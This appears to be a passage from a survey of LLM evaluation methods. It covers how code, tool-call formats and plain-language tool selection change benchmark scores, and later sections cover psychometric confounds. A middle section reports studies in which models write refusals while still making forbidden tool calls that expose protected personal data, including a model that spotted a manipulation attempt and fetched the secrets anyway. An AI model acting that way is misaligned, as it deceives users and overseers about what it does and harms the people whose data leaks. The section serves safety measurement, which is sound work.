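| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 70.5 | 11th to 4th |

With Python, six leading models gained 28 points on average, and all 12 models gained about 20 on average. Rankings with and without Python correlate at about 0.63, so a model's unaided rank only roughly predicts its rank with Python. Sonnet's 52-point gain needs careful interpretation because the test ran it without extended thinking. This gave it little chance to work through the puzzles by itself, and Python partly made up for that restriction.

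Answering in Python did not help every model. GPT-OSS-120B's three-point drop could be chance, but on an easier set of 266 puzzles DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 82.7 to 71.8 per cent. Pati and colleagues argue that the Python condition also tests whether a model can turn an informal description into a program that can search for a solution. If so, the two scores won't necessarily rank models the same way.

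Gains and losses outside mathematics are just as uneven. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, gave seven models a virtual computer for tasks in six areas other than programming. GPT-5 gained 10 points in mathematics and lost 7 in biomedicine. MiniMax-M2 gained 14 in chemistry and lost 12 in following instructions. The virtual computer also provided file storage and internet access, so these changes can't be attributed to code alone.

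### Code in place of training to reason

If running code on a computer makes up for a model's weak step-by-step working, it might substitute for the training that produces reasoning models. Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks* with a method called CodeAdapt, which lets an ordinary model alternate between prose and code that a computer runs. CodeAdapt also shows the model two worked examples, chosen from those the model itself produced from five practice problems because they helped it most on the other practice problems.

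Across four models and eight tasks, CodeAdapt averaged 66.5, compared with 61.9 for related reasoning models and 46.6 for the ordinary models reasoning in prose. It did better than the reasoning models at correcting typos (70.2 against 57.8) but much worse on AIME competition mathematics (48.8 against 71.8). The comparison somewhat favors code, because the reasoning models didn't get worked examples.

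Two of the models have published scores with and without code, and with and without examples, which allows a fairer comparison. Each score is an average over the eight tasks.

| Model | Prose | Prose with examples | Code | Code with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 44.7 | 50.1 | 50.6 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.6 | 53.5 | 50.5 | 68.0 |

Code or examples alone added 3 to 6 points, but together they added 20 to 25. The models evidently needed examples of how to use code before it helped them much. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, DeepSeek V3 scored 22.1 per cent in prose, 12.6 with code alone and 71.6 with code and examples. An evaluator who tested code without examples would have concluded that code made the model worse.

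A gain in the code condition does not always come from running code. CodeAdapt allows code but does not require it. On one reading-comprehension task, Gemini almost never used code, yet its score rose from 54.2 to 60.6. It scored 58.1 with examples but no code, so most of the rise probably came from the examples.

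## What does a tool-use score measure?

A tool-use score combines how well a model chooses an action with how well it writes that action down. Most benchmarks report only the combined result, so a formatting error can look like a poor choice of action.

### The anatomy of a tool call

Suppose a user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 and a height of 5. The harness has already given the model a list of functions, with a name, a description and a set of arguments (inputs) for each. The call then takes five steps:

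1. The model decides whether to use a function and, if so, which one. Here it should pick `calculate_triangle_area`.
2. It fills in the arguments, a base of 10 and a height of 5.
3. It writes the call in the required notation, for example `{"name": "calculate_triangle_area", "arguments": {"base": 10, "height": 5}}`.
4. The harness reads this text, runs the function and sends back the result.
5. The model answers the user or makes another call.

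A missing bracket in step 3 usually lowers the score as much as the wrong function in step 1. A model scores 68 per cent if it picks the right function 95 per cent of the time, fills in the arguments correctly in 90 per cent of those cases, and writes 80 per cent of the resulting calls in valid notation. A model with rates of 80, 90 and 95 per cent gets the same score, although the first model fails mostly on notation and the second mostly on choosing the function.

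The best-known test of this ability is *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) say that no standard benchmark existed before theirs, partly because it is hard to judge when a call is valid. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a simplified version, lets evaluators check a model for tool-calling problems before giving it harder tasks.

The scoring software can also be wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 tasks from four families of tool-calling benchmarks, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92. In one task, a user wanted to cancel two flight bookings and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent made the right changes and gave the right total, $708, but failed because the scorer checked for "1628", which included the cancelled flights. In another, an agent that should have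 returned two orders transferred the user to a human instead. It got full marks because the scorer counted an unchanged database as correct. Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend separate scores for making the right calls, completing the task and producing the right outcome. They ran only one model on each benchmark, so the error rates could differ for other models.

### JSON calls and Python scripts

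In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) changed the notation for tool calls and kept the tasks the same. They gave 14 models 309 tasks from the fourth version of BFCL. Each model either called the functions directly in JSON or wrote a Python script that called them. The functions only returned the arguments they received. The scorer compared function names and arguments with an answer key, and a script that crashed scored zero.

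| Model | JSON (%) | Script (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 | 87.7 | +1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 | 86.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9 | 85.8 | +3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9 | 87.4 | +6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 81.9 | +2.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 76.1 | 80.3 | +4.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5 | 84.1 | +10.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 | +10.6 |
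| GPT-5 | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 66.7 | 68.3 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 | −26.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 | −19.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3 | 55.0 | −24.3 |

The channel made a large difference for three of the fourteen models, which scored 20 to 27 points lower with scripts than with JSON. The other eleven did as well or better with scripts, and their gains kept the averages close, at 78.6 for JSON and 77.0 for scripts.

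Patel and colleagues attribute the failures to line breaks. The three models wrote a backslash and the letter n where the script needed a new line, although the prompt had warned them not to, so Python rejected any script longer than one line. This may have happened because the models sent the script inside a tool call, as the argument of a function that runs commands. JSON writes a line break as a backslash and an n, so the models may have mixed up the two notations.

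This explanation is probably incomplete. A separate test used 52 tasks, each a chain of 2 to 20 calls, for which scripts usually need several lines. GPT-4o still scored 86.5 per cent with scripts, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 80.8. Only GPT-4.1 did much worse with scripts, scoring 40.4 per cent compared with 98.1 in JSON. In another test, with 31 tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's script score rose from 45.2 to 80.6 per cent when the prompt listed 128 functions instead of only the relevant ones. If the model couldn't write line breaks, a longer prompt wouldn't have raised its score.

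Patel and colleagues also describe the three as older models and conclude that success with scripts depends on a model's generation. But GPT-5.4-mini came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, neither of which lost points.

Scripts can also help in ways that have little to do with choosing functions. When a task required 100 separate calls, Claude Sonnet 5 never produced the full set in JSON but always did with a script. A script can make the calls in a short loop, much as a few lines of code can solve a large Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.6-Sol, however, managed all 100 in JSON.

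### How one fault can hide agreement

JSON and script scores correlate at about 0.15 across the 14 models, which suggests that the two tests have little in common. Without GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, the correlation is about 0.83, which suggests that the tests give largely similar results about which models are good at calling functions. Campbell and Fiske would call both correlations validities, because they compare different methods of measuring the same trait. Both figures were calculated for this reference from the published scores.

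Three models can make this much difference because their script scores are so far from the rest. They account for about 65 per cent of the variance in script scores, yet all three scored slightly above average in JSON. If line breaks did cause most of their losses, one narrow fault hid a fairly strong agreement between script and JSON scores as measures of the trait.

But the 0.83 figure is open to question, because the three excluded models are exactly the ones that did worse with scripts, and removing the largest disagreements from almost any data will make the rest agree better. The argument for excluding them is that a misplaced line break has no bearing on whether a model chose the right function. The arguments against are that the line-break explanation doesn't fit all the results, and that a company planning to use scripts will have to deal with the fault.

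The higher correlation is also uncertain because it is based on so few models. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.95, which overlaps the interval for all 14 models, −0.41 to 0.63. Removing GPT-5-nano as well lowers the correlation to 0.75. Much of the remaining correlation comes from the Anthropic models doing better than the OpenAI models in both channels. Among the five Anthropic models, the correlation is about zero, though their scores are so close together that chance could easily hide a real relation.

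A better remedy would be to repair the line breaks automatically, rerun every model's scripts and publish the scores before and after. This would correct the fault and keep every model in the comparison. An evaluator who still wants to exclude some models should choose the exclusion rule, such as a maximum share of scripts with syntax errors, before seeing the scores, and report the correlation with and without the excluded models.

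Errors in the answer key would also affect both channels and could make them agree for the wrong reason. Patel and colleagues cite the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, but say it found errors in a mode that uses a language-model judge, which they did not use. The audit found the errors in BFCL's rule-based scorer, which disagreed with experts on 40 of 200 tasks. That rate may not apply here, since Patel and colleagues used their own scorer, but avoiding a language-model judge does not remove the problem.

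### Choosing tools in plain language

*Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) dropped tool-call notation almost entirely. The models read a user's message and wrote YES or NO beside the name of every available tool. For comparison, the same models also made ordinary structured tool calls. None of the tools took arguments, so the test covered only the choice of tools. An answer was correct only if it selected exactly the right set.

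The study ran 6,400 trials on ten models. The trials used only 32 messages, half to a fictional music venue and half to a mental health service, with two versions of the prompts and five repeats. Accuracy rose from 69.1 per cent with structured calls to 87.5 per cent with the YES/NO list, and every model improved. Models with publicly available weights gained 26 percentage points on average, and the others gained 11.

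Some of that gain may not come from the notation. The list makes a model consider every tool, whereas a model making structured calls can forget the second or third one it needs. Johnson and colleagues mention this as a likely cause. The instructions also differed. In the music venue prompts, the list version asked whether topics had come up or were relevant, but the structured version told models to call functions only for topics that were "clearly mentioned". One customer said lawn seats sounded expensive and wished there was a way to lower the cost. The expected answer was the discounts tool, so a model that took the structured instructions literally could easily fail. A JSON checklist with the same instructions and a true or false for each tool would have separated these effects from the effect of notation.

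Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, repeated the study with 14 models and their own harness. The YES/NO list again did better, by 62.3 per cent to 47.4, and 11 of the 14 models improved. But two models produced 627 of the 755 errors in the structured condition. Mistral 7B, which has no built-in tool calling, failed all 320 trials, and Qwen3-VL failed 307. Somma and colleagues scored both as zero. If each model counts equally, the average gain is 12.5 points with these two and 8.5 without them.

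Seven models have scores for both structured calls and the list in each study, and their results are hard to reconcile.

| Model | Structured, original | List, original | Structured, replication | List, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 94.1 | 18.8 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 78.4 | 94.7 | 69.7 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.2 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.8 | 95.0 | 82.1 | 48.3 |
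| GPT-5 | 85.9 | 92.2 | 80.3 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.6 | 82.5 | 59.4 | 79.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 39.7 | 90.0 | 67.8 | 67.2 |

Kimi K2 gained 50 points from the list in the original study and lost about half a point in the replication. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 12 points in the original and lost 34 in the replication, although the replication has only partial data for it. Across the seven models, the structured scores in the two studies correlate at about −0.13, and the gains from the list at about −0.18. Seven models are too few to rule out a real relation, but these results don't suggest that a model's benefit from plain language is a stable property.

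Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 85.3 to 18.8 per cent, far too much to be chance. The replication recorded no errors for it, so the calls went through but selected the wrong set of tools. Somma and colleagues reached the models through an intermediary platform and suspect that the way the platform connects to them may have caused the drop. If so, the lower score reflects the harness at least as much as the model.

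### Do the tools themselves help?

A model can call a tool correctly and gain nothing from it. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave three models school mathematics problems with distracting sentences added. GPT-4.1 mini solved 90.7 per cent by reasoning in prose but only 76.6 per cent with a calculator. When its calls returned a useless placeholder, it solved 48.8 per cent. According to the paper, the calling procedure caused most of the drop from 90.7 to 48.8, and the calculator accounted for the recovery to 76.6. The placeholder may itself have confused the model, which would exaggerate both effects, but the overall loss of 14 points doesn't depend on it. Fan's forced function calls also lowered GPT-4o mini's mathematics score, though there the model had almost no room to write out its working.

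Training a model to use tools could improve it even if the tools do nothing. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two agents that answer questions about images and can write code to crop a picture or do a calculation. The study compares each agent with the same agent told not to write code, and with a separate model trained on examples from DeepEyesV2's pool. The tool steps in those examples were rewritten as ordinary reasoning, so this training included no tool calls.

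Between them, the two tool-free alternatives also solved 93.2 per cent of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0 per cent of those that Thyme solved with tools. These figures are slightly high because the alternatives had two chances at each problem. Comparing each agent with and without tools is more informative. On questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, it answered 9.3 per cent correctly only with tools and 9.4 per cent correctly only without them. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5 and 4.0 per cent.

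The separately trained model scored higher than DeepEyesV2 did with tools on 12 of 15 benchmarks, often by about a point. That suggests the training examples matter more than the tools, but the two models' training wasn't closely matched, because Guo and colleagues filtered the problems and had a larger model rewrite the reasoning.

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a closer control. They trained each of two vision models on the same problems, both with and without a tool for zooming in on part of an image, and then tested every version without the tool. Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.6 per cent after training with the tool and 64.4 after training without it, and Qwen3-VL scored 68.1 and 67.8. Almost all of the improvement in unaided performance therefore came from practice on the problems. The tool could still help when it was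 available. Qwen3-VL's developers had already taught it to zoom, and before this training it averaged 61.2 per cent with the tool and 53.0 without it.

DeepEyesV2 also did better with tools on some benchmarks. Its score rose from 33.1 to 41.5 on TreeBench, a test of detailed image understanding, and from 83.3 to 88.1 on ChartQA, which asks about charts. When Guo and colleagues kept the agent's code but blanked out the result, the agent still scored 39.0 and 87.1, so most of the gain did not depend on the tool's output. Writing the code may have helped the agent work through the question, or being told not to write code may have disrupted an agent trained to write it.

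## Does a refusal in text carry over to tool calls?

A refusal in text often does not carry over to tool calls. Models that decline a harmful request in chat frequently carry it out when they have tools, and some write a refusal while making the call anyway. How often this happens depends a good deal on what researchers count as a forbidden call.

A difference in refusal rates between chat and tool calls can distort measurements of capability, because a low score can mean either that a model cannot do a task or that it declines to. Suppose a model can complete 80 per cent of a set of tasks, but declines 60 per cent of them in chat and only 10 per cent through tool calls. If it declines easy and hard tasks alike, it scores 32 per cent in chat and 72 per cent with tools. The second score is more than twice the first, although the model's ability is the same in both channels.

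A model's own explanation for a refusal may not show whether the refusal will carry over to tool calls. In an example published by Anthropic, a model said it could draw a cat in text characters, and drew one, but when asked for a bomb it said it couldn't make any visual art. Other claims of inability are true when the model can only write text, but not when it has tools. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models tasks written for tools but provided no tools. Gemma 4 12B declined 64 per cent of the harmless tasks at least partly because it lacked the means. When the prompt falsely stated that it had tools, that figure fell below 10 per cent.

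Refusals hardly affect scores on ordinary questions. In *HealMed* (2026), a set of medical questions in nine languages, none of four closed models explicitly refused more than 0.44 per cent of the questions. Refusals matter much more in tests of harmful tasks, so developers often run these tests on "helpful-only" models, which are trained to comply with any request, as Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes.

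### The GAP benchmark

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, counted the cases in which a model refused in words but made the forbidden call. They gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Most scenarios asked for protected data, some directly and some with pressure or deception. Others made legitimate requests, as controls. They ran each scenario with three versions of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request), one neutral, one with added safety instructions and one with added encouragement to use tools. The experiment, run in February 2026, produced 17,420 usable results.

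The software scored text and tool calls separately. It recorded a contradiction when a model attempted a forbidden call and its final message contained a refusal and none of the personal data planted in the tools. Under the prompts that encouraged tool use, the share of text refusals accompanied by a forbidden call ranged from 7.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 79.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266). With safety instructions, the range was lower, from 1.0 per cent for Claude to 31.3 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2. There were still 219 contradictions, in about 5 per cent of the runs with those instructions, and all six models produced some.

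When encouraged to use tools, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call and then disclosed personal data in 54 per cent of runs, while contradictions occurred in 28 per cent. A contradiction requires a refusal, so a model that never refused would have none.

### How much of the gap is a contradiction?

GPT-5.2's 79.3 per cent is less surprising given that the instructions told models to "always call the relevant tools first to gather information before responding". The benchmark scores only the final message, after all the calls have finished. A model that looks up some records, sees that they are confidential and declines to pass them on therefore gets the same score as one that announces a refusal and fetches the records anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira accept this, but argue that the query itself is the violation, because a real database would receive it immediately. That is a fair point about privacy,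 but it doesn't show that the model's words and actions conflicted when it made the call.

The definition of a forbidden call is also broad. The mock tools returned all their data whatever the query, and the data was labelled as sensitive in the tool descriptions, so in four of the six fields any call to a data tool counted as forbidden. Legitimate requests set off the same rules in 3.8 per cent of control runs (14.2 per cent for DeepSeek), which is too few to explain the main results. But a mock tool can't show what a model would do in a system with real access controls. In one run, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it but requested the secrets anyway, reasoning that the tools would check the user's permissions.

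Refusals were easier to identify. The software looked for phrases such as "I cannot", and its results matched those of a language model judge in 97.1 per cent of the cases checked. In 135 of the 140 disagreements, the software had missed a refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore call their rates conservative. The number of contradictions is conservative, but figures such as 79.3 per cent may not be, because counting the missed refusals would also increase the total number of refusals.

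Blocked calls are a more serious problem because blocking produces part of the measured gap. In a third of the runs, the software stopped forbidden calls and notified the model. A model that then writes "I cannot access these records" is reporting an inability, but the phrase matches the pattern used to detect refusals. Cartagena and Teixeira's breakdown of failures includes 511 contradictions from the runs without blocking, and their overall rates imply about 1,000 in total. Contradictions therefore occurred in roughly 11 per cent of runs with blocking, compared with 6 per cent without. Blocking also kept personal data out of the models' replies, so some runs that would otherwise have counted as disclosures would count as contradictions.

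With the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80 per cent of runs, and the other models in 21 to 33 per cent. But Claude called no tool in 74 per cent of its runs. In runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden ones 11 to 24 per cent of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mainly avoids tools and is not better at following policy. That goes too far, because making no call is the right response when almost every useful call is forbidden. Leaving out the runs without calls removes most of the correct behaviour. A better check is whether a model that avoids tools here still uses them readily for legitimate requests.

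### The same request with and without tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of order by comparing separate runs. They wrote 2,304 prompts in four fields, giving each request a chat version and two tool versions, one of which applied more pressure. They identified unsafe calls with rules that check the arguments, for instance whether the model asked for protected health data or left an authorization field empty. The rules flagged only 1.4 to 3.4 per cent of harmless runs, depending on the model. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests in chat and how many of those refused requests led to an unsafe call in the ordinary tool version.

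| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Unsafe call after a chat refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75 | 52 |
| Mistral 7B | 44 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 13 |
| Command R7B | 67 | 10 |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to tool calls more than twice as often as Llama's. Llama's figure is doubtful, though, because the model made unsafe calls on 29 per cent of harmful requests in this comparison but on 45 to 61 per cent at the start of three follow-up experiments. Command R7B's figure is low partly because it seldom uses tools. It called one for only 40 per cent of harmless requests.

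The chat prompts never mentioned tools, but the tool prompts named specific ones, so the wording changed along with the channel. Rodríguez and colleagues kept each request the same and changed the instructions and tools around it. These are average refusal rates for harmful requests across their eight models.

| What the model received | Refused (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat instructions, no tools | 92 |
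| A prompt saying it had tools, but no tools | 94 |
| Tools, and a request to answer in prose | 77 |
| The same, with a standing instruction to use tools | 69 |
| Tools, and a direct instruction to use them | 53 |

Every model refused less often when given tools, even when the prompt asked for prose. Some of that drop may come from a change in scoring. A language model judged the replies in the two conditions without tools, while software checked for the harmful calls in the three with tools.

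The fall in refusal rate ranged from 16 points for Gemma 4 12B to 84 for Llama 3.1 8B, although both had refused about 94 per cent of requests in chat. Across the eight models, the correlation between refusal rates in chat and under the direct instruction to use tools is only about 0.14, which Campbell and Fiske would call very poor validity. But seven of the models refused at least 89 per cent of requests in chat. Scores this similar leave little variation to correlate with the tool results, so they can't show which models will refuse to act.

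The effects are smaller when the tools are harmless and the model still answers in prose. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests with images, giving them tools for tasks such as zooming in or reading text. With tools, failures to refuse rose by 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo, the largest increase. The failure rate was almost the same with a dummy zoom tool that returned the original image (34.2 per cent) as with a real one (34.0 per cent), so the images the tool returned probably did not cause the increase.

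### The refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful chat requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new prompt's refusal signal is how far its representation lies along that direction.

The signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, all except Llama. In every model, a weak signal helped predict unsafe calls. Choosing whichever run had the weaker signal, between a safe run and an unsafe one, would identify the unsafe run 76 to 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

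To test whether the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, Gupta and colleagues reset it to its value in chat. This prevented 90 per cent of unsafe calls in Gemma but only 13 to 34 per cent in the other models. The reduction came mostly from models making no call, and 80 to 96 per cent of the calls they still made were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to influence whether a model makes a call more than whether the call is safe.

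The name "refusal signal" may also be wrong for some models. Removing the direction raised Qwen's refusals in chat from 78 to 94 per cent and Gemma's from 66 to 100, whereas removing a refusal signal should lower them. Rodríguez and colleagues found that models' internal states still distinguished harmful from harmless requests when tools were present, but that the models were less likely to refuse at the same measured level of harm. This suggests that the models detect harm in both channels, but that detection leads to refusal less consistently when they have tools.

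### Training on text refusals

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models produce text and choose tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training has mainly affected the text. If the processes were completely separate, teaching a model to refuse in text would not change its tool calls. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested this on seven small open-weight models in *Before Retrieval Begins*.

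The test used 296 harmful requests, each with a web address, and a single tool that fetched the page. Before any extra training, 33.6 per cent of the calls for harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn. The page had not yet arrived, so its contents cannot have prompted these refusals. Fetching a page does little harm in itself, but on average 74.5 per cent of the answers that followed were harmful.

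Mistral 7B had the opposite problem. It fetched the page for only 8 per cent of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven, so a test that measured only tool calls would have ranked it safest. But it often answered from its own knowledge instead, and overall it gave harmful answers to 67 per cent of the requests.

Nawal and colleagues then trained each model on 80 other harmful requests paired with text refusals and 80 harmless ones paired with ordinary answers. None of the training examples involved tools.

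| Model | Harmful requests leading to a call, before (%) | After (%) | Harmless requests leading to a call, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9 | 28.4 | 95.9 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5 | 29.7 | 94.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3 | 50.7 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2 | 28.0 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

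In the first three models, tool calls for harmful requests fell by 20 to 62 points while calls for harmless ones stayed at about 95 per cent or above, which is evidence against completely separate processes for text and tool calls. The other four runs are hard to interpret because Llama 3.2 3B also fetched pages less often for harmless requests, Qwen2.5 7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and Granite and Mistral 7B stopped using the tool altogether.

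Each model had only one training run, and all the runs used the same settings. The harmless requests were only for a summary of the page, so they did not test whether the trained models had also begun to refuse legitimate questions on sensitive subjects. Even the three models with clear improvements still made the tool call for 28 to 51 per cent of harmful requests.

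## Can a method built for people be applied to language models?

Campbell and Fiske's design suits language models well because an evaluator can give every model every test in every channel, and repeat the whole set as often as the budget allows. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, put each of 300 questionnaire items to each model 30 times, always in a fresh conversation, which nobody could do with people. But the statistics that go with the design are a poor fit, because evaluators don't have enough models.

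### Few models and many relatives

Repeated runs make each model's score steadier, but they don't increase the number of models in the sample. Contreras estimates that the study would have needed about 50 models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40, and it had 25.

Models from one developer also form a family, often with shared training data and methods, so a second model from the same family adds less information than an unrelated one would. A correlation of 0.49 observed across 30 independent models is reliably above zero. But if similarities within families make the 30 equivalent to only 12 independent models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.12 to 0.83. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by resampling whole families rather than single models when they calculated their uncertainty.

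Public leaderboards list thousands of models, but many are variants of one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac cut one leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591, largely by removing redundant ones. Kearns also doubts that the models on a leaderboard represent any wider population. Companies might release only the models that do well in internal tests, and the field changes so fast that a pattern in one year's models may not appear in the next year's.

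### How a time trend merges two skills

Schoolchildren with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older. Unrelated abilities can also correlate across language models, because newer models are better at nearly everything.

Suppose developers release four models a year and improve their models' route planning and translation every year through entirely separate work. Each cell in this invented table gives a model's planning score followed by its translation score.

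| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 35, 35 | 55, 55 | 75, 75 |
| Second model | 35, 45 | 55, 65 | 75, 85 |
| Third model | 45, 35 | 65, 55 | 85, 75 |
| Fourth model | 45, 45 | 65, 65 | 85, 85 |

Within any one year, planning and translation scores have a correlation of 0, but across all twelve models they correlate at 0.91. Differences between years account for 267 of each score's total variance of 292, and the two skills share all of that variance. They share none of the remaining 25, which comes from differences within a year, so the overall correlation is 267 ÷ 292 = 0.91. An evaluator who saw only the pooled scores would conclude that planning and translation were nearly the same trait. Subtracting each year's average from the scores brings the correlation back to 0.

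The same trend would distort a multitrait-multimethod matrix. If release date accounted for half of the variance in every test in the invented matrix of three traits and three channels, and the original correlations held for the other half, each new correlation would be 0.5 plus half of the old one.

| | Without the trend | With the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different channels | 0.49 | 0.75 |
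| Different traits, both in tool calls | 0.605 | 0.80 |
| Different traits, different channels | 0.245 | 0.62 |
| Estimated correlation between traits | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Estimated method share for tool calls | 36% | 18% |

Tool calls still fail the comparison with same-trait correlations, because the order of the correlations hasn't changed. But the three traits now look almost interchangeable, and the channel seems to matter half as much as before. Ignoring release dates therefore makes a test look less dependent on its channel than it is. If models had improved faster in one channel than another, the order could also have changed.

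Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured this trend on a public leaderboard, using the 96 configurations (one model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Correlations between benchmarks averaged 0.79. In a three-factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the benchmarks' shared variance, and release date explained about half of the differences between configurations on that factor. When Zhu subtracted the part of each score predicted by release date, the largest factor's share fell by 14.9 points, to about 60 per cent. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points in advance and reports the test as failed. Release date therefore explains a good deal of the apparent general ability in this sample, but a large common factor remains after adjusting for it.

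Subtracting the trend isn't always right, since newer models really are more capable. Someone choosing between two models should leave it in, but judging whether two benchmarks measure different things requires seeing the correlations with and without the trend.

### Separating size from capability

Models released on the same day can still differ enormously in size, which creates the same problem. Kearns studied size directly, using 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. The method starts with a curve that predicts a model's score on each task from its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it):

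score = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (log size − b)))

Here c is the score from guessing, b is the log size at which a model gets halfway from guessing to a perfect score, and a sets how steeply the curve rises. Size alone explained between 12 and 52 per cent of the variance, depending on the task. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64 before Kearns removed the part that size predicts, and 0.48 afterwards. So size produced some of the agreement between tasks, but most of it remained.

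Kearns then built what the thesis calls a structured capabilities model, which changes the usual factor model in two ways. A language model's size influences its capabilities, and a curve like the one above replaces the usual straight-line relation between capability and score. The useful comparison is between versions that have one or both of these changes.

| Version | Largest factor | Second | Third |
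|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, no size | 72% | 16% | Not stated |
| Curve, no size | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| Curve, with size | 41% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of the variance that the tasks have in common. The middle row shows that the dominant 72 per cent factor split up when Kearns changed the line to a curve, and adding size then made almost no further difference. This counts against Kearns's argument that including size exposes the factor as an illusion, a stand-in for the number of parameters. The curve matters because a large gain in ability may add only a few points near the top and bottom of the scale. The three factors in the last row still follow size fairly closely, so they do not measure capabilities with the effect of size removed.

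The full version predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis somewhat better than a rival method, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.47. About 70 per cent of the difference came from a single task, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

None of this shows how the output channel affects scores, because every question used the same one. The questions were all multiple choice, and the software took whichever letter the model gave the highest probability, so no model could fail by writing its answer badly. If some models are better at the multiple-choice format itself, that advantage is included in the common factors. Campbell and Fiske had the same problem with four tests of technical knowledge that all used the same answer sheets.

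### Epoch AI's second component

Developers don't publish the size of most closed models, so analyses of the best-known models usually rely on scores alone. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research group Epoch AI, used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance, then the sum that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on.

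The first component explained about half of the variance, and all the weights listed for it were positive, so a model that scored high on it tended to do well on everything. The share was higher in other data sets: 75 per cent for one factor across 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 90 per cent for one component across 19 models in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). These percentages aren't comparable, because they depend on which benchmarks and models were included. Comparing 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within a subject area such as mathematics and 0.68 between areas, and warned that a wide spread of release dates raises such figures.

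A single large component could mean that one underlying ability drives performance on many kinds of tasks. It could also mean that developers are improving many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all, as in the example of planning and translation. Epoch AI calls these the "deep" and "contingent" worlds, and notes that benchmark scores look much the same in both.

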